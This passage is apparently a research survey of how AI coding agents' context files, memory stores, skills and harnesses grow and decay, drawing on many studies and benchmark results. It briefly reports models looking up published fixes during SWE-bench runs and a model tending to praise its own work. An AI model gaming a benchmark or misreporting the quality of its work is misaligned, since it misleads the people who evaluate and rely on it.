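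This is better evidence of cause than the field data, since Chakrabarti decided which maintainers got comments. But a shorter version of the experiment, in which some maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks, complicates the explanation. Their lists were at least as short as those of maintainers who read relevant comments, although the lists satisfied about 5 percentage points fewer of the rules. So comments can shorten a list even when they contain no relevant reasons, and relevant comments mainly helped maintainers keep the right instructions.

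The reduction in length also depended on the format, and almost all of it disappeared when maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the set fields. A typical "because" clause in a context file may be closer to these notes than to the structured comments that worked.

Stronger maintainers built up more excess:

| Maintainer model | Excess without comments | Excess with comments |
|---|---|---|
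| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 207% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 572% | 221% |

These figures come from a single run of 15 rounds on 64 tasks. Without comments, Opus 5 ended with nearly seven times as many instructions as the original requests contained. It satisfied 45.3% of the rules, and Haiku 4.5 satisfied 40.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Comments helped Opus 5 the most in absolute terms but still left it with about three times as many instructions as the original requests. One possible explanation is that a more capable model generates more plausible fixes for each vague complaint, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

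The result matters because agents already edit their own context files. Zarzycki found that 24.5% of the commits to these files carried a marker left by an AI tool, and some AI-assisted commits have no marker. If the result holds for real files, better models could make those files grow faster.

The tasks needed only two or three instructions and never changed, so they were very different from a real project. Chakrabarti's small test on 11 real context files is closer. A model read each repository's history and wrote a comment for every instruction, then another model used the comments to prune the file, removing 17% of the instructions. Agents followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions with these pruned files, about 2 points more than the 42.1% they followed with the original files. With files pruned without comments, they followed 37.6%.

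### Why vendors' text turns over faster

Part of the reason vendors seem to prune their instructions and project maintainers don't is that the researchers counted different things. Paixão and colleagues included every removal, while Chakrabarti's deletion hazard leaves out rewrites. Vendors' removals were also concentrated in a few releases, so much of what looks like pruning may be replacement.

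OpenCode's developers must have replaced most of its instructions during 2025. In June, 87% of its instruction segments, which are mostly single sentences, also appeared in Claude Code. Later that year, up to 90% matched Codex instead. The developers did not need to know the reason for each old sentence, only that they preferred the new set. For the same reason, a maintainer who is afraid to delete a single line may be willing to replace the whole set.

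Vendors probably also have more opportunity to revise. Their developers work on the agent every day and hear from many users when it misbehaves. They also have a financial motive to revise, because they send every sentence in the stack with every user's requests. For a maintainer of an open-source library, the context file is a minor part of the job. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

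Vendors remove more text even though their records are not much better. Fewer than half of their changes came with a reason for the new wording, yet they removed most of what they added. This counts against the idea that developers need a written reason for the wording before they can delete it, although those who work together may remember reasons they never wrote down.

The two kinds of text also serve different purposes. Many context files contain facts about the project, and 72.6% of the repositories Zarzycki studied had rules about building, setting up or delivering the software. The command that builds a project may stay correct for years, so such instructions should have a high survival rate in a well-kept file.

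Many rules begin as reactions to a single error. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), and 78% said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked one personal system for six weeks. Of 118 failures, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to a fix in code or configuration. The system had a policy of recording a lesson after every repeatable mistake but no routine for retiring old lessons, and its owner pruned the rules only once.

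### Do context files help?

The growth might be worth paying for if longer files made agents more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories that had context files. With the developers' own files, the agents' success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than with none, a difference that could easily be chance, and costs rose by up to 19%. With files that the agents generated themselves, results were slightly worse, which could also be chance, and costs rose by more than 20%.

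The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which are commonly included, didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner.

By contrast, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories and found that its median running time was 28.6% lower and its median output 16.6% lower with a context file. They did not check whether the changes were correct, only that a sample of 50 looked like real attempts.

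*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks, with 288 graded runs. With the full context file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. Codex's running time and output hardly changed. For Codex, one study therefore found that context files save effort, another that they add to it, and a third that they make hardly any difference. The studies used different tasks and versions of the model, so each result could be right for its own setting.

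Khatri's study was too small to settle whether there was an effect on agents' success. By its own estimate, it had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 points. Its more useful finding may be that in near misses, agents usually failed because of a design or implementation mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented.

A context file seems most useful when it states something the agent can't work out from the code. In one of Khatri's repositories, the context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner, though on only five tasks. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested cases where developers wanted new code written differently from the existing code. Without guidance, agents wrote working code in the desired style in 0 of 120 attempts.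 Adding one rule to the context file raised this to 117.

A benchmark that only checks whether code works would miss that effect, because both styles pass the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between following an instruction and completing a task. The flat success rates therefore don't show that context files are useless, but they do suggest that most of what people write in them has little effect on whether the code works.

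Agents that follow good instructions may also follow outdated ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of their choices. But *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they never followed. So a maintainer who leaves an old rule in place can't assume that it is harmless or that it has any effect.

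It is less clear that the length of an instruction file itself does harm. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable effect of file size on whether Claude Code followed an instruction, across 1,650 sessions. The instruction was deliberately trivial, so agents might still follow harder ones less often in a long file. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that length made no significant difference to how often agents succeeded.

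These results may help explain why so few people delete instructions. A surplus instruction adds a little to the cost of each run but rarely makes a task fail, so nothing draws attention to it. But a maintainer who deletes a necessary instruction may get complaints the same day.

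## Do agents get worse as memories and skills pile up?

An agent's memory store can change its behaviour even when its developers change nothing, because each session writes to the memory that later sessions read. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe this with the formula

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)

where Mₜ is the memory before session *t*, Hₜ is the conversation in that session, U is the procedure that writes memories, and θ stands for its settings, including the model it uses. U and θ can stay the same for months while M keeps changing.

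### Fifty sessions with the same user

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure this. Its six scenarios include a lifestyle assistant that tracks a user's budget and diet, and an assistant that helps a programmer plan changes. They tested ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiments, an artificial user states a set of facts in the first eight of 50 sessions, and the researchers ask about them at ten checkpoints.

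They distinguish four kinds of degradation:

- *Compression* is the loss of information when the system shortens or rewrites its records. In session 4 of one run, the user mentioned being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. The memory was a running summary, and as it grew, the line about the brand drifted towards the end. The harness cut the summary from the end whenever it was too long, and by session 35 the brand was gone.
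- *Interference* happens when a fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out. A user gives their library membership number and later mentions an uncle's and a cousin's. When the user needs the number again, the agent may find the cousin's.
- *Revision* failures happen when a fact changes. The user moves to a new coworking space, and the agent still names an old one.
- *Maintenance* failures come from work on the agent itself. For example, a new model takes over the summary and drops facts that the old model had kept.

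These are the losses for six of the ten memory systems when they used GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | Compression: facts missing at session 50 | Interference: fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Revision: changed facts answered with the wrong version | Maintenance: extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw conversations) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
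| MemoryOS (files conversations by topic) | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem (extracts short records) | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |
| Self-managed (the model edits its own notes) | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Summarize (rewrites one summary every session) | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating (latest session in full, older ones in a summary) | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

Naive RAG and MemoryOS lost no facts but often gave an outdated answer. Consolidating memories worked very well for retrieving the current version of a fact that kept changing, but it lost almost every fact that the user had stated only once.

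These figures come from a stress test and don't predict what an ordinary user would see. Zhu and colleagues limited the summaries to about 2% of the length of the conversations they covered, which partly explains the heavy losses. They also gave each changing fact 24 versions in 50 sessions, and a fact such as which coworking space someone uses rarely changes that often.

The losses also depend on the model, so agents don't inevitably get worse over 50 sessions. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the self-managed notes lost more than 6% on any of the four measures. When the researchers skipped the memory system and gave Haiku 5.5 the whole history, about 122,000 tokens, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about early facts at session 50, compared with 8% for GPT-4o mini.

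But a better model helps less when a separate search chooses what the model reads, because the model can't use a passage that the search failed to return. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Haiku 5.5 raised accuracy at session 50 from 19% to 92% with self-managed notes, but only from 58% to 69% with Naive RAG.

Some questions stayed hard even when the model could see the whole history. After a fact had changed 30 times in a 200-session history, GPT-6 Luna could name the current version 83% of the time but could say how many versions there had been only 6% of the time, though a program could track that number with a counter.

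Users may not notice any of these failures. With Naive RAG, the agent rarely said it didn't know and increasingly gave somebody else's details. But the researchers had told it to reply with only a name or number, which discouraged it from admitting ignorance. When they turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell further, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

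### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer can come from what the agent wrote down, what it found when it searched, or how it used what it found. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. First, the agent works as usual. Then they replace its search with a perfect one, which returns every relevant item in the agent's own memory. Finally, they bypass the memory and give the model the relevant passages from the original conversations. In the last two conditions, the model also receives the competing facts, such as the cousin's library number, so it still has to choose between them.

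Suppose an agent gets these results on 100 questions:

| Condition | Correct answers | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as usual | 50 | |
| Perfect search of its own memory | 80 | 30 errors from retrieval |
| Original passages | 95 | 15 errors from writing |
| (All questions) | 100 | 5 errors from using the evidence |

The developers of this agent should probably work on its search first. Writing better records would add 15 correct answers only if the search were already perfect, because the agent would still have to find those records. This is one reason the researchers use the gaps to identify the stage likely at fault, rather than to divide the blame exactly.

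In one case, a user said that their budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, and later that Alex's app, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven systems wrongly answered StarlingBank.

Naive RAG found sentences naming both banks, but not the ones explaining whose app CoinWatch was. The sentence about StarlingBank began with "It", so it seemed to be about the user's app. Perfect retrieval corrected the answer. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, stored the names of both apps but nothing linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so only the original passages helped. Three of the six systems needed better retrieval and three needed better writing to memory, though the user would have seen the same wrong answer from all six.

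### When a new model takes over the memory

At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory but kept the one that answered questions. They compared each run with another in which they kept both models.

When GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the self-managed notes lost an extra 18% of the early facts they had held. When Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, they kept 21% more. But switching to a newer model isn't always safer. When Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in the Consolidating system, another 64% of the facts disappeared. Haiku 5.5 also loses more facts than its predecessor when it runs that system from the start, so the upgrade introduced the new model's tendency to lose facts. A developer could install a better model and find that the agent had forgotten most of what it knew about its users.

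The systems that store separate records or search raw text changed by at most 3 percentage points. They mostly add to memory and seldom rewrite what is already there. Naive RAG has no model that writes its memory, so its change is zero by definition.

The researchers counted only facts from the first eight sessions, which were in memory long before the change at session 30. This result therefore doesn't show how well the new model recorded later facts.

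### Can more memory make an agent worse than none?

AgingBench tests whether an agent still knows old facts, not whether it has become less useful. By session 50, the agent may also have learned a lot from the 42 sessions since the facts were stated.

Studies of agents that learn from earlier tasks address this question more directly, but their results conflict. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents worked through a long series of tasks without resetting their memory. Agents using an existing memory system gradually overtook those with no memory, and agents using a version that also kept the results of checks on each entry gained a larger lead.

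By contrast, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that kept condensing their experience into written lessons improved briefly or levelled off, then got worse, sometimes performing worse than the same agents without memory. Agents that kept raw records of earlier attempts did better.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that stored information helps only when something governs it. That seems too strong, since just keeping the raw records did fairly well. But this isn't a complete solution, because Naive RAG kept everything and still got worse at finding the right fact. A sensible design would probably keep the original records and treat summaries as replaceable.

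### Copied once, then left alone

Skills accumulate differently, because people usually write or copy them on purpose. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.8 million SKILL.md files, including copies, in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. These files hold a skill's main instructions. Skills have no central package manager, so developers reuse them by copying the folder.

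*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,462 software engineering skills in ordinary projects to the published skills they came from. About three quarters were nearly identical to the original when developers adopted them, and 53% never changed afterwards. Of those unchanged copies, 40% came from a skill that its author had since updated, so they lacked any fixes in the update.

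Developers who maintain their own skills mostly add to them. Gao and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 256 such skills and found 6.1 additions for every removal. However, they excluded skills with more than 340 changed lines, which would leave out many wholesale rewrites. In context files, rewrites accounted for most of the deletions, so the true ratio for skills may be lower.

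Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, looked at every change instead of only the first and latest versions. Among 5,628 frequently edited skills, 13% of changes simplified something, and about 15% fell into the two categories that most clearly add material. Only 2.4% restructured a skill. A language model classified the changes and agreed with human labels about 82% of the time, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The figures count changes, not words, so one long addition can outweigh several small cuts. Still, they suggest that people who actively maintain skills tidy them, mostly by trimming text within the existing structure.

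Even changes meant to improve skills often have no visible effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 changes meant to improve security. One scanner detected fewer serious risks after 15% of the changes and more after 12.5%; the other detected fewer after 11% and more after 7%.

### Most of the defects are omissions

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice on writing skills from 29 online sources and turned it into a list of 26 "smells", or signs of poor quality. The 238 popular skills they checked had an average of 10.5 smells each, and only one had none.

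Most of the smells are things a skill leaves out, so they don't necessarily show decay. For example, 69% of the files had no step for checking the result, and 94% had nothing to discourage the agent from finding reasons to skip a required step. Only one file was over the recommended limit of 5,000 words. Fixing most of these defects would make the skills longer.

There is also little evidence that the defects build up with age. Hong and colleagues followed 142 skills over 35 weeks and say the smells tend to get worse. But new skills kept entering the sample for most of that time, and once all 142 were present, the share with each smell stayed about the same. Most skills seem to have started with their defects and kept them. The study also doesn't establish whether the smells make agents perform worse, and its automatic detector makes a fair number of mistakes (an F1 score of 0.78, where 1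 is perfect).

A good skill can also go out of date. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote skills for 57 software projects and checked them against 105 later releases, chosen because they were likely to matter. Each release made part of the skills wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The agent got no warning and could still load and follow an outdated skill. This resembles the ageing Parnas described in software that fails to keep up with a changing world.

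Duan and colleagues then gave six models the full list of code changes and asked them to update the skills. GPT-5.4 changed about 75% of the outdated lines, but 44% of the lines it changed weren't ones the researchers had listed as outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, with an F1 score of 70%. Newer models may well do better.

### How large a collection can an agent use?

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from collections of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from collections of 200.

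*Skill-Use* (2026) instead found that performance dropped when a collection grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30. With larger collections, the agents usually failed by using no skill rather than by picking the wrong one.

How the harness presents the skills matters too. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated household with up to 2,000 skills. With 1,000 skills, the agent scored 47.9 when it saw them all in full and 72.1 when it saw compressed versions. Its performance with compressed versions fell again at 2,000. Harnesses normally show only short descriptions, so they avoid the worst losses, but a large enough collection still seems to lower performance.

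Agents that write their own skills can reach that size without anyone planning it. The *SoK* (2026) survey warns of "skill debt" in such collections. In one example from *SKILL-KD* (2026), a set of spreadsheet skills held 50 rules and 2,930 words after many small edits, including repairs that mentioned particular cells. Each repair had fixed a real failure, but a rule about cells P6 to Q6 is unlikely to help with other spreadsheets.

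### Where the comparison with old software breaks down

Skills behave quite like old software. People copy them and miss later fixes, the world changes around them, and the ones developers maintain tend to grow. Size is a problem for memory stores too, because an agent with more entries has more wrong ones to choose from, much as a programmer has more code to search in a large program.

But a memory system that summarises can lose a fact simply because the user kept talking, whereas a program's text stays the same until someone changes it. The loss can also be sudden. In one run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and left five.

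Memory is also far cheaper to replace than a software system like OS/360. Based on the costs Zhu and colleagues list, processing one user's 50 sessions and answering the test questions with GPT-6 Luna works out at between 6 cents and $1. The true cost is somewhat higher, because they left out repeated calls and models that ran on their own machines. Even so, a developer could rebuild a user's memory with a different system for a few dollars.

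Rebuilding works only if the developer has kept the original conversations. It also won't help if the new system has the same fault as the old one. For example, a new summary with the same word limit will probably drop similar kinds of detail.

Skill collections can shrink easily too. In *SkillFlow* (2026), a system created about 63 skills during training and repeatedly removed those it rarely used, until 11 remained and the collection stopped changing. That worked on a fixed set of task types, where an unused skill probably wasn't needed. Removing rarely used skills would be riskier for the retailer, whose skill for handling a product recall might go unused for three years. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that merging skills instead of deleting them can remove details a particular task needs.

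Wiping an agent's entire memory is safe only if everything important in it is also stored elsewhere. If the retailer's agent promised a customer a refund and recorded the promise in its notes but not in the order system, wiping the notes would erase the record of the promise along with the clutter.

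## Do better models let developers remove parts of the harness?

The best reason to expect agents to age differently from old software is that their models keep improving. The argument has four steps:

1. Much of a harness exists to make up for things the model does badly.
2. Models improve quickly, so many of those weaknesses disappear.
3. Developers can then delete the parts that dealt with them.
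4. Each new model therefore renews the system, where programmers could only have patched an old program.

There is good evidence that better models have made some parts of the harness unnecessary, and developers have deleted some of those parts. But harnesses don't necessarily shrink overall, because many of their parts never had to do with a model's weaknesses, and developers use better models for harder work, which often needs new parts.

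### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, March 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of removing parts of a harness that lets Claude write whole applications over several hours without human help.

An earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared what it treated as its context limit, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. The new harness also added a planner agent, which turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification, and an evaluator agent, which clicked through the application looking for faults because the model tended to praise its own work. When Opus 4.6 arrived, Rajasekaran removed the "sprints", in which the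 agent had to build one feature at a time.

| Part | Purpose | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Stop the model from finishing too soon | Yes | Removed | No |
| One feature at a time | Keep long work coherent | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Planner | Expand a short request into a specification | No | Added | Yes |
| Evaluator | Find faults the model overlooks in its own work | No | Added, checks every sprint | Yes, but only after the build |

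When Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, the Opus 4.5 harness, with its extra agents, cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. But the harness's version was playable, while the characters in the single agent's version ignored the player's controls.

With Opus 4.6 and the simpler harness, Rajasekaran built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

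These results show that a developer can remove parts of the harness after a model upgrade and still get a working product. They don't show how much the deletions saved, because the old and new harnesses built different applications and the model changed at the same time. But over two upgrades, Rajasekaran removed two parts and added two, and concluded that the range of useful harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but shifts to different designs.

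### One tool and a very good model

The minimal harness mini-SWE-agent is the best evidence that a strong model needs little help. It gives the model one tool, which runs shell commands. It never summarises the conversation, so a run ends if the conversation outgrows the context window. The often-quoted figure of 100 lines covers only the agent's core. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines.

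Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores for many models in this harness on all 500 of the benchmark's tasks. These are the results for successive versions of Claude Opus, as of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Tasks solved with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

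Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because the best models solve nearly all of it. The harness stayed minimal throughout, so the improvement must have come mostly from the models. SWE-bench's own team, which also ranks models with mini-SWE-agent, says it doesn't tune the setup to raise scores.

Some of the scores for other models may be too high. Vals AI's figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 40 of the 45 hardest tasks, but it solved only 22 when Liu and Han ran it in mini-SWE-agent without internet access. In their earlier runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Vals AI doesn't say whether its sandboxes blocked the internet, and other settings may have differed too. The main point still holds, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks and 93% of 391 easier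 ones in mini-SWE-agent without internet access.

Larger harnesses may still save money. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent at $1.36 per task, and 76.4% in Codex at $0.65 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, at about a third of the cost.

A poor setup can also hold a model back. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. It changed all three at once, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed.

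Liu and Han tested more directly whether a year of harness development had helped. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from September 2025 and in a current one. The model solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks with the old release and 35 or 36 with the current one. The old release cost $0.73 per task and the current one about $1.65, largely because the old one didn't turn on extended thinking by default. The year of changes seems to have helped this model little on this kind of work, though 45 tasks may be too few to reveal a moderate improvement.

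### Testing the parts separately

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which parts a better model makes unnecessary. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change the planning, the tools and the context management separately. They tested three sizes of the Nemotron 3 model, along with Mistral Medium 3.5. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

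| Model | Full harness | Without the planning tool | With a shell instead of file and search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3, 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron 3, 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron 3, 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The smallest model needed both parts. Without the planning tool, it often stopped before editing anything. The largest Nemotron model did at least as well without either, and using only the shell cut its costs by about half.

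However, a part that no longer improves results may still be worth keeping. For the two strongest models, the planning tool cut costs by about 30%, mainly because they spent less time rechecking their work after an edit.

A model's overall score is a poor guide to which parts of the harness developers can remove. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, scored highest of the four models with the full harness but 23 points lower with only a shell. Yet on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored about 7 points higher with only a shell.

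Fan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence on successive generations. In published SWE-bench Verified results, the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests on harder repair tasks, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular among DeepSeek's models, where OpenCode helped the mid-strength models most and the weakest and strongest very little.

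Context management doesn't follow this pattern. With a 32,000-token window, Fan and colleagues found that shortening or summarising old material helped the largest Nemotron model most, raising its success rate by 45 to 52 points, compared with 11 to 14 for the smallest. A strong model can solve many more tasks if it has room to finish them, so it loses more when it runs out of room. With a 128,000-token window, the average gain across the four models was under 3 points.

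Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found much the same with a different harness, which shortened old tool results and interrupted the model when it kept repeating a failed command. These changes raised the number of tasks a Qwen model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169 with a context window of about 20,000 tokens, but made little difference with a window of about 262,000. Lewis tested the changes together, so the results don't show which mattered most.

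Context management is unnecessary, then, when the window is large enough for the task, but a longer task can fill a larger window. Compressing the context when there is still room can hurt performance. Hu and colleagues found that it lowered the scores of two strong models by 4 to 5 points on a benchmark where the agent has to remember detailed requirements for a long time.

Several specialised harnesses for machine-learning competitions organise the agent's work, for example by building a tree of possible solutions and choosing which to develop. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four of these with a single agent that worked for 24 hours and decided for itself what to try next.

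With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the single agent won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best specialised harness. With the smaller Gemma 4, one specialised harness had a higher average than the single agent, though the difference could be chance. The biggest improvement in the study came from letting the model run the code it wrote.

The single agent wasn't always cheaper. It used about $12 of tokens per run, while one of the specialised harnesses used about $2, because it sent its whole history again at every turn. Both amounts were small compared with the cost of the hardware.

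Brilliantov and colleagues call their agent minimal, but it ran on OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues chose as their example of a *complex* harness. The study therefore shows that strong models no longer need several layers that developers once built on top of a coding agent, but not that they can do without the coding agent's own harness.

### Harder tasks need new parts

Most of the evidence for deletion comes from repairing bugs, a task that developers have been working on for years. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, which asks an agent to study an existing program and write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. Here the larger harnesses mainly helped the newest models:

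| Harness | Score with Qwen3.7-Max | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Weaker models in both families got no such consistent benefit from OpenCode. They apparently couldn't make good use of the extra tools.

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. The most useful addition was a set of subagents written for this kind of task, which studied the original program's behaviour, compared the new version with it and reviewed the result. General-purpose subagents, for jobs such as designing the architecture, lowered the scores. A developer building a harness for bug repair would have had no reason to write the subagents that helped most.

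Hu and colleagues turned off the models' extended thinking and allowed 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, so the models might need less help under normal conditions. Even so, the results fit Rajasekaran's experience with the evaluator, which became a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably but still helped on the hardest parts of a build.

The harness might well shrink if users gave a better model the same tasks, but under Lehman's law of continuing growth they will ask for more. Developers are already building further layers on top of harnesses. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent. Databricks, a data company, has built Omnigent, which coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses and has no editing loop of its own.

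### Parts that were never about the model's weaknesses

Some parts of the harness don't make up for poor reasoning, so a better model wouldn't replace them. Even if the retailer's model never misread the refund policy, the retailer would still want the refund tool to refuse large payments without a manager's approval, because the customer might be lying or using a stolen account. It would also still need the connection to the order system, a way to resume after a server crash, and a screen where staff can take over a conversation.

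The same is true of coding agents. The harness of OpenAI's Codex includes rules about which commands may run, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and sandboxes for three operating systems. OpenAI also makes the models inside Codex, and it has kept adding to the harness while improving them.

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) followed three harnesses whose developers started with very different ideas. One of them, LangChain's DeepAgents, originally had a lot built in. Its developers have since dropped its general system prompt, cut the text explaining how to use its tools, and made planning an option for one model instead of the default for all.

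Pi, by contrast, began as an attempt at the smallest useful harness, with four tools and a prompt of about 300 tokens. The file containing its loop is still only 796 lines, but the repository around it has grown to 146,170 lines. Its developers had dismissed coaching individual models, yet they now maintain a program of nearly 3,000 lines that generates a catalogue of models' quirks. They also wrote a specification of similar length for saving sessions so that an agent can recover from a crash.

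The third harness, DeepSeek's DSH, consists of about 230 plugins. Dai found that all three had arrived at much the same design:

- a small loop, or one borrowed from another project
- a saved record of each session, though DeepAgents has this only in part
- a list of models' quirks, kept as data
- information that loads only when the agent needs it
- standard places to attach extensions

Three projects can't show where all harnesses are heading, and their developers know one another's work. DSH even uses one of Pi's packages. But Barbaste and colleagues found a similar pattern in extensions across eleven harnesses, of which nine support skills and eight support MCP, a common standard for connecting tools. Most of what Dai's three harnesses agree on is infrastructure, rather than advice to the model about how to work.

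Better models can make the catalogue of quirks longer, which weakens the argument that progress removes complexity. A better model may need fewer workarounds, but it can have quirks of its own, and developers can't delete the old entries while anyone still uses the older models. A company that runs only one model can delete them once it switches to a new one.

### Which parts will probably shrink

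*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws a useful distinction. Parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step skills, tend to become unnecessary. Those that manage context or separate the roles of different agents don't obviously depend on how strong the model is. The experiments mostly support this, although some parts fall in between:

| Part of the harness | Likely direction | Reason |
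|---|---|---|
| Fixes for one model's habits, such as context resets | Shrinks | The habit may disappear with the next model |
| Rules that fix the order of work, such as sprints | Shrinks | Strong models can organise more of the work themselves |
| Planning and file tools | Depends on the model | Some models need them, and others only save money with them |
| Evaluators and specialised subagents | Moves to harder tasks | They help most where the model is still unreliable |
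| Context management | Stays | Some tasks will outgrow any window |
| Permissions, sandboxes and crash recovery | Stays | A capable model can still receive a harmful request or lose its server |
| Integrations and user interfaces | Grows | Users want the agent to work in more places |
| Support for different models | Grows if users can choose the model | Each new model may need its own settings |

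The parts most likely to shrink are often small. Removing a reset procedure or a page of instructions can make an agent simpler and cheaper to run, but it won't offset much of the half million lines that Codex gained in ninety days. A better model therefore seems more likely to slow the growth of a commercial harness than to reverse it. A small company that builds an agent for one fixed job has a better chance of shrinking its harness, since most of its additions may be workarounds.

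### Finding out what a part does

Developers can delete a part safely only if they know what it does, and even the person who built it may not know. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify its harness failed for this reason. Rajasekaran removed many parts at once, couldn't match the original's performance, and found it hard to tell which of them had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

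But that method can mislead when two parts do the same job, like the retailer's two identity rules. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5 edited files through the shell instead. It solved 36 and 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in two runs, about as many as with the full set. When they restored the editing tools and removed the shell, the model solved 34. A developer could remove either part but not both, because the model would then have no way to edit a file.

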